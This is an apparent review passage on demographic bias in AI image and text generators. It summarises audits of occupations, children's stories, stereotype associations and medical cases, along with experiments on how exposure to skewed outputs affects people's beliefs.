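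These results may be consistent with one another. The 2023 description drew partly on requests from trial users, some of whom may have asked for women, and it predates OpenAI's tuning of the rewriting step. The other tests used different prompts, and ChatGPT may not have rewritten those prompts in the same way. But a comparison of one figure from 2023 with one from 2026 could show almost any trend, depending on which figures are chosen.

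Comparisons that gave the same prompts to an older and a newer model are more reliable, and two of them found some improvement. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced fewer pictures of men than Stable Diffusion XL, and 4o image generation produced pictures of a wider range of people than DALL·E 3, but most of each newer model's pictures still showed men. Girrbach and colleagues found that the larger models they tested were not noticeably less biased than the smaller ones.

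The evidence after 4o is harder to interpret because the measurements used different methods. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that 67% of the people 4o drew were white, while the January 2026 audit found 96.9% for GPT Image 1.5. OpenAI's prompts included occupations and moods, but the later audit asked only for a person in general. It also used a different labeller and an API instead of ChatGPT. Any of these differences could account for some of the 30-point gap. If none did, all of the earlier progress on race had disappeared within a year, since even DALL·E 3 had drawn only 90% white people.

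OpenAI has since released two more generations of image models. Running its 2025 prompts on both, with the same labeller and 20 pictures per prompt, would show whether the range of people pictured has widened or narrowed since 4o.

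## What audits of text models have found

Image generators mostly draw men when a prompt names a job. The gender that language models favor is less predictable. They often write engineers and doctors as women, but talking animals and heart patients as male. In many occupations, nearly every fictional worker they create has the same gender.

### Fictional workers in 41 occupations

Van der Linden and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to generate profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. Each request started in a fresh context at the default settings, and the model filled in a form with the worker's name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. DeepSeek wrote 1,000 profiles per occupation, and the other three models each wrote 10,000. The paper reports a total of over 1.5 million profiles, although the counts per occupation add up to about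 1.27 million.

The median top-1 shares across the 41 occupations were:

| Model | Share of the most common gender | Share of the most common race |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |

In a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender. Real occupations are far more mixed, with an average gender entropy of 0.66 bits, compared with 0.15 for Mistral, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Gemini. Even Gemini gave more than 90% of workers the same gender in 20 of the 41 occupations.

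By the same measure, Gemini's racial variety is close to the workforce's on average, with an entropy of 1.26 bits against 1.32, but some jobs have almost none. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers and 96% of cooks Hispanic. In all four models, the Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 percentage points above the official figure.

Some other racial gaps are even larger. The share of Mistral's biologists who were Asian was 87 percentage points above the workforce figure, and the share of DeepSeek's librarians who were Asian was 82 points above. On average, the models underrepresented White and Black workers and overrepresented Hispanic and Asian workers, although double counting in the official figures exaggerates the White shortfall.

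Black workers are underrepresented by 9 percentage points and White workers by 31, but the Black shortfall is proportionally larger. For an occupation with a typical Black share of about 11%, the regression line for the four models combined predicts a Black share of 0.3% in the profiles. GPT-4 did include many Black workers in a few occupations, such as security guards and bus drivers.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the fictional workers were of the gender that is the minority in the real workforce. Twenty of these reversals made a mostly male occupation mostly female. Women are 23% of US chefs, but they were 59% to 100% of the fictional chefs across the four models. Three of the four models also made most chemists and doctors women. Gemini had the most reversals, with ten, including engineers, who were 78% women in its output and are 15% women in the workforce.

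A model that makes every chef a woman might score better on a measure of stereotyping than one that makes every chef a man, but its profiles are just as uniform, and they leave out men, who hold most chef jobs.

Pay was more equal in the profiles than in real life. Across the 25 occupations with official earnings for both genders, the median gap is $7,592 a year in men's favour. The median gap was zero in three models' profiles and $750 in Gemini's. This comparison covers only occupations in which a model wrote profiles of both men and women, and one model had only 11 such occupations.

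### Whether women are over- or underrepresented

Van der Linden and colleagues found that women are modestly overrepresented when results are averaged across occupations. But their pooled regression, which fits one curve to all four models, puts women 6.1 points below their workforce share at the median occupation, where women hold 36% of the jobs.

The same outputs can overrepresent women on average and underrepresent them in typical occupations. Suppose women hold 10%, 20%, 36%, 70% and 90% of the jobs in five occupations, and a model gives them 5%, 85%, 30%, 80% and 95% of the profiles. Women's share of profiles exceeds their share of jobs by an average of 14 points, almost entirely because of the second occupation. In the median occupation, where women hold 36% of the jobs, their share of profiles is 6 points lower. A few reversals as large as Gemini's for engineers can produce this pattern.

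The results for single models are harder to reconcile with the pooled figure. Three of the four are positive, and their simple average is about +5 points. The paper's main results use robust regression, which gives less weight to unusual occupations. Its appendix also lists the coefficients from an ordinary regression, and converting those into percentage points in the same way gives a different picture:

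| Model | Women's shift, robust regression | Women's shift, ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 points | +10.6 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 points | +10.4 points |
| Mistral-medium | +6.9 points | +10.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 points | +1.4 points |

The sign of Gemini's estimate depends on the regression method, probably because robust regression gives less weight to occupations like engineer and software developer, where Gemini wrote far more women than expected from its other results. Pooling the four models changes which occupations look unusual, so the pooled estimate may differ from the average of the four separate estimates.

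The ordinary regression has wider margins of error, and all four of its 95% intervals include zero or come within a fraction of a point of it. Gemini's runs from about −9 to +13 points, so the audit doesn't settle whether these models write too many or too few women in a typical occupation. But the shortage of Black workers doesn't depend on the method. The ordinary regression puts their share at the median occupation between 0.04% and 2.2%, depending on the model.

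The figures for Asian workers have the same problem as those for women. On average, the models put Asian workers 12 points above their workforce share, but at the median occupation three of the four models put them 3 to 4 points below it. The high average comes from a minority of occupations, such as biologist and librarian, that some models filled almost entirely with Asian workers.

### Stories about talking animals

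In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six language models the opening of a story in which an animal says "I must go to the river" and then arrives there, and asked for up to three sentences to complete it. They used seven animals, four destinations and up to three temperatures, and ran each combination 50 times, producing 23,800 stories. They then used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal. UW News publicised the University of Washington study in August 2026 in *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026).

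The researchers compared the models with 1,327 people who had completed nearly the same story. That survey comes from The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), which also counted more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular picture books. The last column here is the female share among characters with a gender:

| Source | No gender | Male | Female | Female, if gendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
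| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Survey respondents | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| Picture books | 2.6% | 66.1% | 31.3% | 32% |

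Only 513 of the 23,800 stories had a female animal, and more than half of those animals were cats. Eight of the 3,400 bears were female. The choice of animal affected gender much more than the destination or the temperature did. Birds, for instance, had no gender in 96% of their stories.

The picture books also favour male characters, but by about two to one, compared with 19 to one in the models' stories. This comparison is loose, because a writer can avoid pronouns more easily in three sentences than in a whole book. The survey is a closer comparison. Finkley and colleagues say the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but the people completed only the river story. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so on that story alone the models were closer to five times less likely to write one.

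The ranking of the models again depends on the measure. Mistral has the second-smallest gap between male and female characters, 28 points, because it rarely used gendered pronouns. But among its gendered characters, the female share is the lowest of the six models. It wrote nine female animals, all cats, in 4,200 stories.

Finkley and colleagues argue that avoiding gender hides the imbalance without fixing it. OLMo's stories could be considered fairer than most picture books because a character called "it" is no more male than female, but that depends on how people read them. In an essay for *Publishers Weekly*, Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, describes a 1987 experiment in which mothers reading picture books aloud to their children called animals of unstated gender male 95% of the time. If parents still do this, children will usually hear OLMo's gender-neutral animals described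 as male.

The reason the models avoid gender is uncertain. Walsh hypothesized in UW News that companies use neutrality to avoid bias in ambiguous cases. But "it" is also a normal English pronoun for an animal, and nearly half of the survey respondents gave their animals no gender too. GPT-5.1 wrote far fewer neutral animals than GPT-4o and far more male ones, while the female share fell from 2.8% to 1.8%. Both models come from the same company, so the difference suggests that training choices matter.

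*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for either a daughter or a son. Stories for sons put more emphasis on agency (acting and achieving) and less on communion (warmth and connection with others). Because the prompts state the child's gender, these results concern portrayal only.

### Stereotypes nobody specified in advance

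Most auditors decide beforehand which stereotypes to count. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) instead searched stories from 23 models for any pair of traits that appeared together unusually often. Six of the seven authors work at Giskard, which sells AI testing and so benefits commercially when tests find problems. The team has released the stories, labels and code, so others can check the results.

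Each of the 2,844 prompts combined one of 79 traits of the main character, such as being Jewish or having a low income, with one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages, and each model answered every prompt once, producing about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words. Three small language models labelled 19 attributes of each main character, with disagreements settled by majority vote. In a check of 30 English and French stories, their labels contradicted the human ones 4.8% of the time.

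The researchers measured the strength of an association with a ratio called lift:

lift = share of characters with trait *b* among those given trait *a* / share with trait *b* among all characters

If 10% of all characters worked in finance but 30% of Jewish characters did, the lift, which is the ratio of the second share to the first, would be 3. The researchers kept pairs of group and trait that had a lift of at least 2 and passed significance tests corrected for multiple comparisons, which left 1,580 associations.

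Lift compares a model's outputs only with its other outputs, so it can't reveal a default that applies to every character. If a model made every protagonist a man, men would have a lift of 1 in every occupation and the method would flag nothing. It also can't flag any trait that more than half of all characters share, because the trait's lift can't reach the threshold of 2.

The researchers recruited 247 people in the UK to help decide which associations were harmful. Each person rated 50 pairs on a five-point scale for whether they reinforced a harmful stereotype, and each pair received about eight ratings. The researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4.

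By that standard, about 15% of the associations were harmful. Every model produced some, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models (the paper's appendix gives 20%). More capable models did no better. Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias, but BBQ does not test the characters a model invents.

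The prompts probably increase these numbers because they ask for a story that reveals "many details" about the character's background, and list examples such as ethnicity, religion and immigration status. A user who asks for a short story about a job interview may get far fewer such details. The raters judged harm, not accuracy, and some of the harmful associations reflect real correlations. For example, one association found in all ten languages links poverty with disability, and disabled people tend to have lower incomes.

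About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In English, for example, stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education. Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that models adopt the stereotypes of the culture that a language evokes. Small samples may explain part of this pattern. Each model wrote only 36 stories per trait in each language, so a real association could easily pass the tests in one language and fail them in another. However, the British raters may have missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise.

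The researchers also asked the 23 models to rate the same associations. The models' average ratings broadly agreed with the human ones (rank correlation 0.62). But the models rated gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful than people did, and stereotypes about age, religion, income and immigration as less harmful.

Telling the models not to use stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

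### Patients compared with medical statistics

For a named disease, auditors can compare a model's outputs with the known demographic mix of patients. This avoids much of the argument about whether outputs should match the world, because a set of teaching cases that misstates who gets a disease is inaccurate. Equal shares for each demographic group would be the wrong target for many conditions, such as prostate cancer.

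Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) established the usual method for these audits in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. They had GPT-4 write 1,000 short patient descriptions for each of 18 diagnoses, using ten prompt wordings that asked for demographic details without specifying them. They then compared the patients' demographics with published US figures.

When GPT-4 described patients, it exaggerated real demographic differences in disease. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black people and in women, but 97% of GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients were Black and 81% were Black women. Where it stated a gender, 97% of its rheumatoid arthritis patients were women. For diseases that affect men and women about equally, such as colon cancer, most of its patients were men.

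Asking GPT-4 to consider how common a disease was in each demographic group hardly changed the demographics of the patients it described. When asked to avoid bias, it described too many women and Black patients for every disease, much as image models overcorrect when told to be diverse.

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two models that write out their reasoning before answering. They generated 36,000 descriptions and counted the diseases for which at least one group's share was more than 20 points from the published figure:

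| Model | Diseases with a large racial gap | Diseases with a large gender gap | Median gap for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024 results) | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | +15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | +44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | +31 points |

The two reasoning models, neither of which is current, were no better overall and overrepresented Black patients more. The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, so differences of two or three diseases don't mean much.

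Docking and colleagues suggest that the models write a typical case each time instead of sampling from the range of patients. They read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts, which justified the choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in" but cited no figures. A group can have a higher rate of a disease without making up most of its patients. If a disease is three times as common in a group that makes up 13% of the population as in everyone else, that group will account for about 31% of patients. A model that picks the highest-risk group every time will choose that group in 100% of cases, so the set will be badly skewed even though each case is medically plausible.

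The evidence on gender is somewhat more encouraging. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for 15 heart and circulatory conditions. GPT-4 overrepresented men for 14 of them, by an average of 30 percentage points. For example, 90% of its heart failure patients were men, compared with about 50% in reality. GPT-4o overrepresented men for 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and women for the other four.

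A male default also appears in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, which compared simulated patients with the UK census. Men were 65% of the patients generated by GPT-3.5 and 93% of those generated by a newer GPT model, but 49% of the UK population.

### How text and images differ

Text and image models both portray construction workers as men and nurses as women more consistently than is true in real life. Both also link domestic work with people who aren't White, as Naik and Nushi found for image models.

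Text and image models differ most clearly in how they depict professional jobs and race. Stable Diffusion drew almost only men for historically male occupations, while language models made many such occupations mostly female. White people dominate most sets of generated pictures but fall well below their workforce share in the fictional profiles that language models write. The racial contrast appears even between models from the same company. At the median occupation, about 34% of the people in Gemini 2.5's profiles were White, while a classifier labelled 96% of the people in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image's pictures as White. These two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the picture prompts named neither a job nor a country.

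Language models made most animals and patients male, and the same Gemini image model drew mostly women when asked for a person in general, so text does not consistently favour women or images men. The subject and the developer seem to affect the gender skew at least as much as the medium does.

Post-training is one possible explanation. After years of criticism for chatbots that portray engineers as men, companies may have trained that pattern out or even reversed it. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute Gemini's reversals to tuning of this kind. This explanation would fit with the male default persisting in animal stories and medical cases, which have attracted less attention, and with models rating gender stereotypes more harshly than people do. But outsiders can't inspect the training, and it is unclear why four companies would all have tuned their models to write female chefs.

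Image generation may add to the difference. Guidance can push the share of men in pictures of male-majority jobs towards 100%, as it did in FLUX.2, whereas most chatbots have no equivalent step by default.

The racial gap may come partly from how each audit collects its labels. The profile form had an ethnicity field, so the model had to name one. Writers often mention a person's ethnicity only when they think readers won't assume it, just as captions mention a mechanic's gender more often when she is a woman. A model trained on such text could fill in "Hispanic" or "Asian" too often on a form, yet still produce mostly White characters when ethnicity isn't requested. In images, ethnicity can be judged only from the face, and people in Wei and colleagues' test often misidentified Latino faces, so some characters whom a text model would call Hispanic could be counted as White in images.

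## Whether repeated exposure does harm

An audit can show that a system draws 97% of its engineers as men, but not that anyone is worse off as a result. People who call such a skew harmful usually assume that many people see the outputs, and that what they see is about as skewed as what the auditor counted. They usually also assume that repeated exposure changes what people believe, whom they choose or how they see themselves, and that these changes last long enough, or add up across enough people, to matter. Experiments have mostly tested whether exposure changes beliefs and choices, and nearly all measured the change within minutes.

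### Changes right after exposure

The earliest experiments used image search. Kay and colleagues found that skewed results can shift people's beliefs about how many men and women hold particular jobs, as Reynolds (2022) recounts in *Online search algorithms reflect*. *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes the belief changes in such earlier work as very small.

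The effects are larger when people know nothing about the job. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022), 130 Americans saw search results for four obscure occupations, including peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary (gem cutter). The results for each occupation showed either 90% men or equal numbers of men and women. Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant for the job.

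*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) used more familiar occupations. Its 423 US participants each looked up 22 occupations on Google, uploaded either a picture or a written description of each, and rated which gender they associated with it. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars.

In *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women’s Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2026), 607 people in the US and UK spent at least 20 seconds looking at a mock page of Google results for their lower house of parliament. The page showed either equal numbers of men and women or nine men for every woman.

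*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested how generated pictures affect people's judgements. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results were White men. Participants saw these pictures three at a time, for 1.5 seconds per set, while a control group saw fractals. Before and after, both groups looked at photographs of six real people of different races and genders and picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager.

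| Experiment | People | What differed between the groups or conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vlasceanu and Amodio | 130 | 50% men in the results instead of 90% | Participants chose the woman about 25 points more often |
| Rohrbach and colleagues | 607 | 90% men in the results instead of 50% | Estimates of women's share of seats were about 11 points lower |
| Glickman and Sharot | 100 | Generated financial managers instead of fractals | Choices of White men rose by 7 points more |
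| Guilbeault and colleagues | 423 | Pictures of occupations instead of unrelated searches | Gender associations were 0.06 stronger on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The effect was large in Rohrbach and colleagues' study (0.93 standard deviations) and moderate in Glickman and Sharot's (0.46). Glickman and Sharot's estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 13 percentage points, but a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task replicated the result.

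A simple model can explain why familiarity matters. Suppose someone's belief about engineers rests on 100 remembered examples, 20 of them women, and they then see 20 pictures of male engineers. If they give every example equal weight, their estimate of women's share falls from 20% to 17%. If the belief rests on only five examples, one of them a woman, the same pictures lower the estimate from 20% to 4%.

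Most of the difference that Vlasceanu and Amodio found came from the balanced image results. Participants already assumed that perukers and lapidaries were men, and results with 90% men hardly changed this assumption. In a second experiment with 137 people, however, mostly male results did strengthen the assumption, while results with 70% women reversed it.

Participants may also guess what a study is about and answer accordingly. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four experiments, each using six generated pictures. In one, participants recorded the apparent race and gender of the chefs, dietitians or journalists pictured, then estimated what percentage of that profession in the US is White. The first task draws attention to race just before the question about it.

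Participants who saw varied pictures gave lower estimates than those who saw no pictures on all four questions, which asked about White workers, male workers, bearded Middle Eastern men and Middle Eastern women with head coverings. Uniform pictures raised the estimates on every question except the one about White workers. AlDahoul and colleagues call the lower estimates less biased, but a lower estimate can be less accurate. Only one person in six was White in the varied pictures of professions, so a viewer who took them as representative would greatly underestimate the White share of US journalists.

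There is less evidence about text. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) describes four experiments in which a simulated AI recommended words to describe strangers' character, judged from their faces. The recommendations could reinforce, neutralise or challenge gender stereotypes. These experiments resemble getting advice about a person more than reading a hundred stories in which every engineer is a man.

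### A null result

Wang and colleagues found no change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. They asked 600 people to imagine searching their own phone for a photo of someone with a particular object. Some saw results with errors such as pictures of women wrongly labelled as showing an oven. Others saw the same error on pictures of men, or a neutral error, such as pictures of women wrongly labelled as showing a bowl.

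Participants then answered questions about women and men, and tagged and captioned new photos. After correction for multiple tests, the groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

The experiment tested mislabelled objects, not unequal shares of men and women, so it doesn't directly contradict the other experiments. It also used a stereotype that participants already knew, the association of women with kitchens, so one more page of results may have added little. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effects are too diffuse and long-term for a short experiment to detect. That may be true, but it would explain any null result from a short experiment, so a longer study is needed to test it.

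### Whether the changes last

Glickman and Sharot provide the best evidence that repetition strengthens an effect, though it concerns judgements of emotion rather than demographics. Participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and after each judgement they saw the answer of an AI biased towards "sad". Over 300 trials, the share of their first answers that were "sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. Judgements didn't drift when participants saw other people's answers instead.

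The longest follow-up for gender among the studies covered here is three days. Guilbeault and colleagues gave their participants an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. Three days later, only the group that had looked up pictures still showed a stronger association than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues treat this result as suggestive, partly because researchers dispute the test's reliability.

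Claims about lasting change across a population therefore go well beyond the experiments. In the simple model above, someone who remembers 100 engineers and sees 240 pictures of male engineers over a year would estimate that 6% of engineers are women. But that assumes they forget nothing, meet no new engineers and give a generated picture as much weight as a real person. AlDahoul and colleagues found that it made no difference whether participants were told the pictures came from an artist or an AI. This suggests that people don't discount pictures for being AI-generated, but not that they give them as much weight as real colleagues.

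The effects on people's lives are even less certain. Rohrbach and colleagues estimated that seeing fewer women in pictures led participants to give lower estimates of how many women hold seats, which in turn lowered the perceived electability of female politicians by 0.17 points on a scale from −5 to +5. The experiment randomised the pictures but not the participants' estimates, so the 0.17 figure depends on the assumption that nothing else influenced both those estimates and the electability ratings.

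Van der Linden and colleagues cite earlier research on self-image, in which people who didn't see themselves in a profession were less likely to consider it attainable. Applying that research to generated pictures is an inference, since none of the experiments above tracked career plans.

### What people see

Auditors count every output a system returns for a fixed list of prompts, but most people see a different set of outputs. Users often state the gender they want, generate several pictures and keep one, or edit the result. Some pictures stay on one person's computer, while others reach millions of viewers.

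Suppose an image generator gets 1,000 requests for an engineer. The figures below are invented, but they show how the share of men can change at each stage:

| Stage | Men | Women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 requests that leave gender open | 679 | 21 | 97% |
| 300 requests that state a gender, half for each | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| All generated pictures | 829 | 171 | 83% |
| Pictures users keep (20% of men, 30% of women) | 166 | 51 | 76% |
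| Views (1,000 per picture of a man, 500 per picture of a woman) | 166,000 | 25,500 | 87% |

An audit of neutral prompts measures only the first row. Users' choices can also increase the skew. Participants in Kay and colleagues' experiment gave higher ratings to search results that fitted the stereotype, and users with the same preference might discard the few women the generator draws.

The pictures in exposure experiments can also be more extreme than those people normally encounter. Rohrbach and colleagues searched Google for 84 chambers of parliament in 56 countries. The share of women in the results was significantly below the real share for 20 chambers, significantly above it for 21, and roughly equal to it for the other 43. Their mock page with nine men per woman was therefore unusually skewed for a search engine, though that ratio wouldn't be unusual for an image generator asked for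 a pilot or a construction worker.

### Weighting prompts by use

Most audits give every prompt equal weight. Suppose a model draws 97% men for "engineer", 40% for "teacher" and 2% for "nurse". The unweighted average is 46% men, but if users send 1,000 requests for engineers, 300 for teachers and 200 for nurses, 73% of the people drawn are men.

To estimate what people see, the auditor weights each prompt by the number of views its outputs receive:

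seen share = Σ *vᵢ sᵢ* / Σ *vᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the group's share of the views of outputs from prompt *i*, and *vᵢ* is the number of those views. If the auditor has data on requests but not on views, they can set *vᵢ* to the number of requests and *sᵢ* to the group's share of generated outputs. The result then describes what the system produces for its users rather than what the public sees.

Calculating the full figure requires data from both the provider and the sites where the outputs appear. The provider's logs record how often people send each prompt, how many prompts state a demographic attribute, and which outputs people download. Websites and social networks have the view counts, but they may have no record of which prompt produced a picture or whether an AI made it. Prompts can contain private information, so a provider might release only totals for broad categories, such as requests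 for an engineer with no stated gender.

A provider could also let an auditor draw prompts at random from its logs and generate one output for each draw. The sample would then weight prompts by how often people use them. It would also include users' own wordings, which an auditor's list might miss.

Without logs, auditors have to use proxies. Guilbeault and colleagues checked that their findings about online images held after accounting for how often Americans searched for each category on Google Images. Search frequencies are useful for a similar check on an image generator, but people may search for different kinds of images than they generate. An auditor who uses search data should therefore report the unweighted result as well.

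Even a perfect weighted average hides differences between viewers, just as a pooled share hides differences between occupations.

### When several models share a default

Using several systems can offset their defaults only if those defaults skew in different directions. The defaults of the two commercial image models in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* partly cancelled out because one model drew mostly women and the other mostly men. If every system draws 95% men, someone who switches between them will still see 95% men.

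Van der Linden and colleagues warn of such an "algorithmic monoculture" in text. Three of their four language models had similar demographic defaults, so someone who generates fictional workers may get much the same people from any of the three. The four models come from companies in the US, China and France. Van der Linden and colleagues think overlapping web data is a likely cause of the similarity, but they did not compare the training data.

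Models may also agree because they reflect the same workforce, for example if they all portray most nurses as women. All four models' profiles depart from the workforce in the same ways, with mostly female chefs and too few Black workers, and these shared departures are better evidence of a common skew.

The audit shows that different models can share the same default, but it does not show how this affects readers. An experiment could test the effect by having one group read stories from several models with the same default and another group read stories from models with opposite defaults.

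### Generated outputs as training data

Generated pictures and text can end up on the web, where developers may collect them to train the next model. If each model exaggerates a skew in its training data and its outputs are used to train the next one, the skew could grow with each new model.

Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad and happy faces again provides the best evidence for part of this loop. People labelled 53% of the groups of faces as sad when the true figure was 50%. An image classifier trained on their labels classified 65% of new groups as sad. People who then worked with the classifier became more biased, and their answers could in principle have been used as the next training data.

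The size of the exaggeration depended on how noisy the labels were. When Glickman and Sharot used accurate labels and switched 3% of them to "sad", the classifier reproduced the 3-point bias without increasing it. When they used random labels, 53% of them "sad", it labeled every group "sad". A classifier that can't distinguish the groups makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more common label, much as greedy decoding always chooses the more probable word. A generator that samples in the proportions it has learned would stay at 53%, so the result may not apply to image models.

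Even with a model that exaggerates, the loop doesn't have to run away. Suppose women are 30% of the engineers in human-made pictures, each model draws women at half their share of its training data, and generated pictures make up a fraction *g* of each new training set. Over many generations, women's share of the training data settles at

0.30 × (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g*/2)

| Generated share of training data | Women in the training data | Women in the outputs |
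|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 15% |
| 20% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the model's own exaggeration does more damage than the feedback unless generated pictures make up most of the training data. Developers could weaken the feedback further by removing generated pictures or adding balanced ones.

None of these experiments trained an image generator on its own pictures and counted the people in the results. Comparisons of successive commercial models can't isolate the effect of such training, because developers change the captions, architecture and tuning at the same time. The uneven changes that Gupta and Brown found across four generations of Stable Diffusion therefore neither confirm nor rule out feedback.

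### Harm in itself or only through its effects

Some people regard a skewed distribution as harmful even if it changes nobody's beliefs. On this view, a system that almost never depicts women as engineers wrongs women by portraying them as not belonging in the profession. Others consider a skew harmful only if it leaves someone worse off, for example by discouraging a student or keeping an applicant from getting a job.

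One reason to treat skew as a harm in itself is practical. If the effects are as slow and diffuse as Wang and colleagues suspect, waiting for proof could leave a skew in place for decades. But this view needs some way to separate demeaning patterns from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues asked 80 people which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with men or women. More than half of those asked about an object saw a stereotype for only 13 of the 80, and nobody saw one for 18 others, including carrots and traffic lights. If a model put carrots in more pictures of women than of men, it would be hard to say whom that skew harmed.

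The same difficulty arises with a skew that matches the workforce. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (2026) reports a survey that asked a representative US sample what share of women would be appropriate in generated pictures of various social categories, and what they believed the real share was. Respondents preferred real proportions to idealised ones. Many users apparently wouldn't feel wronged by a mostly male set of pictures of a mostly male job, though a survey can't settle what is fair. Their answers also depend on what they believe the real shares are, and skewed pictures might influence those beliefs.

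Wang and colleagues distinguish pragmatic harm, a change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards a group, from experiential harm, which is feeling upset or demeaned. They found little pragmatic harm but clear evidence of experiential harm. When 100 people rated errors from 0 (not at all harmful) to 9 (extremely harmful), women rated errors that reinforced stereotypes 1.06 points higher than neutral ones. Men's ratings differed by only 0.18 points, which could easily be due to chance.

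Felt harm isn't a simple guide either. In a further experiment with 300 people, men were on average more upset by errors that violated stereotypes than by those that reinforced them. Both men and women reacted more strongly to violations involving things people wear, such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man, and men did so more than women. Wang and colleagues argue that developers should give less weight to such reactions if they come from anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people. That is a moral judgement, which is still needed after the effects have been measured.

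The two views lead to different audits. If skew is a harm in itself, the auditor needs only the output distribution for each prompt and a defensible reference to compare it with, and a rarely used prompt can matter as much as a popular one. If only effects count, the auditor needs to know what people see and should test how it influences them, preferably weeks after exposure and using outputs with the same demographic shares the system produces. The right reference then depends on which effect matters most, such as accurate beliefs about the workforce or more girls choosing engineering.

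Suppose one prompt has a skew of 47 percentage points and 100 users a month, and another has a skew of 10 points and a million users a month. Someone who considers skew wrong in itself may want the developer to fix the first prompt before the second, while someone concerned with effects will probably want the reverse. If an auditor publishes the counts for each prompt and any usage data, readers can work out both rankings.
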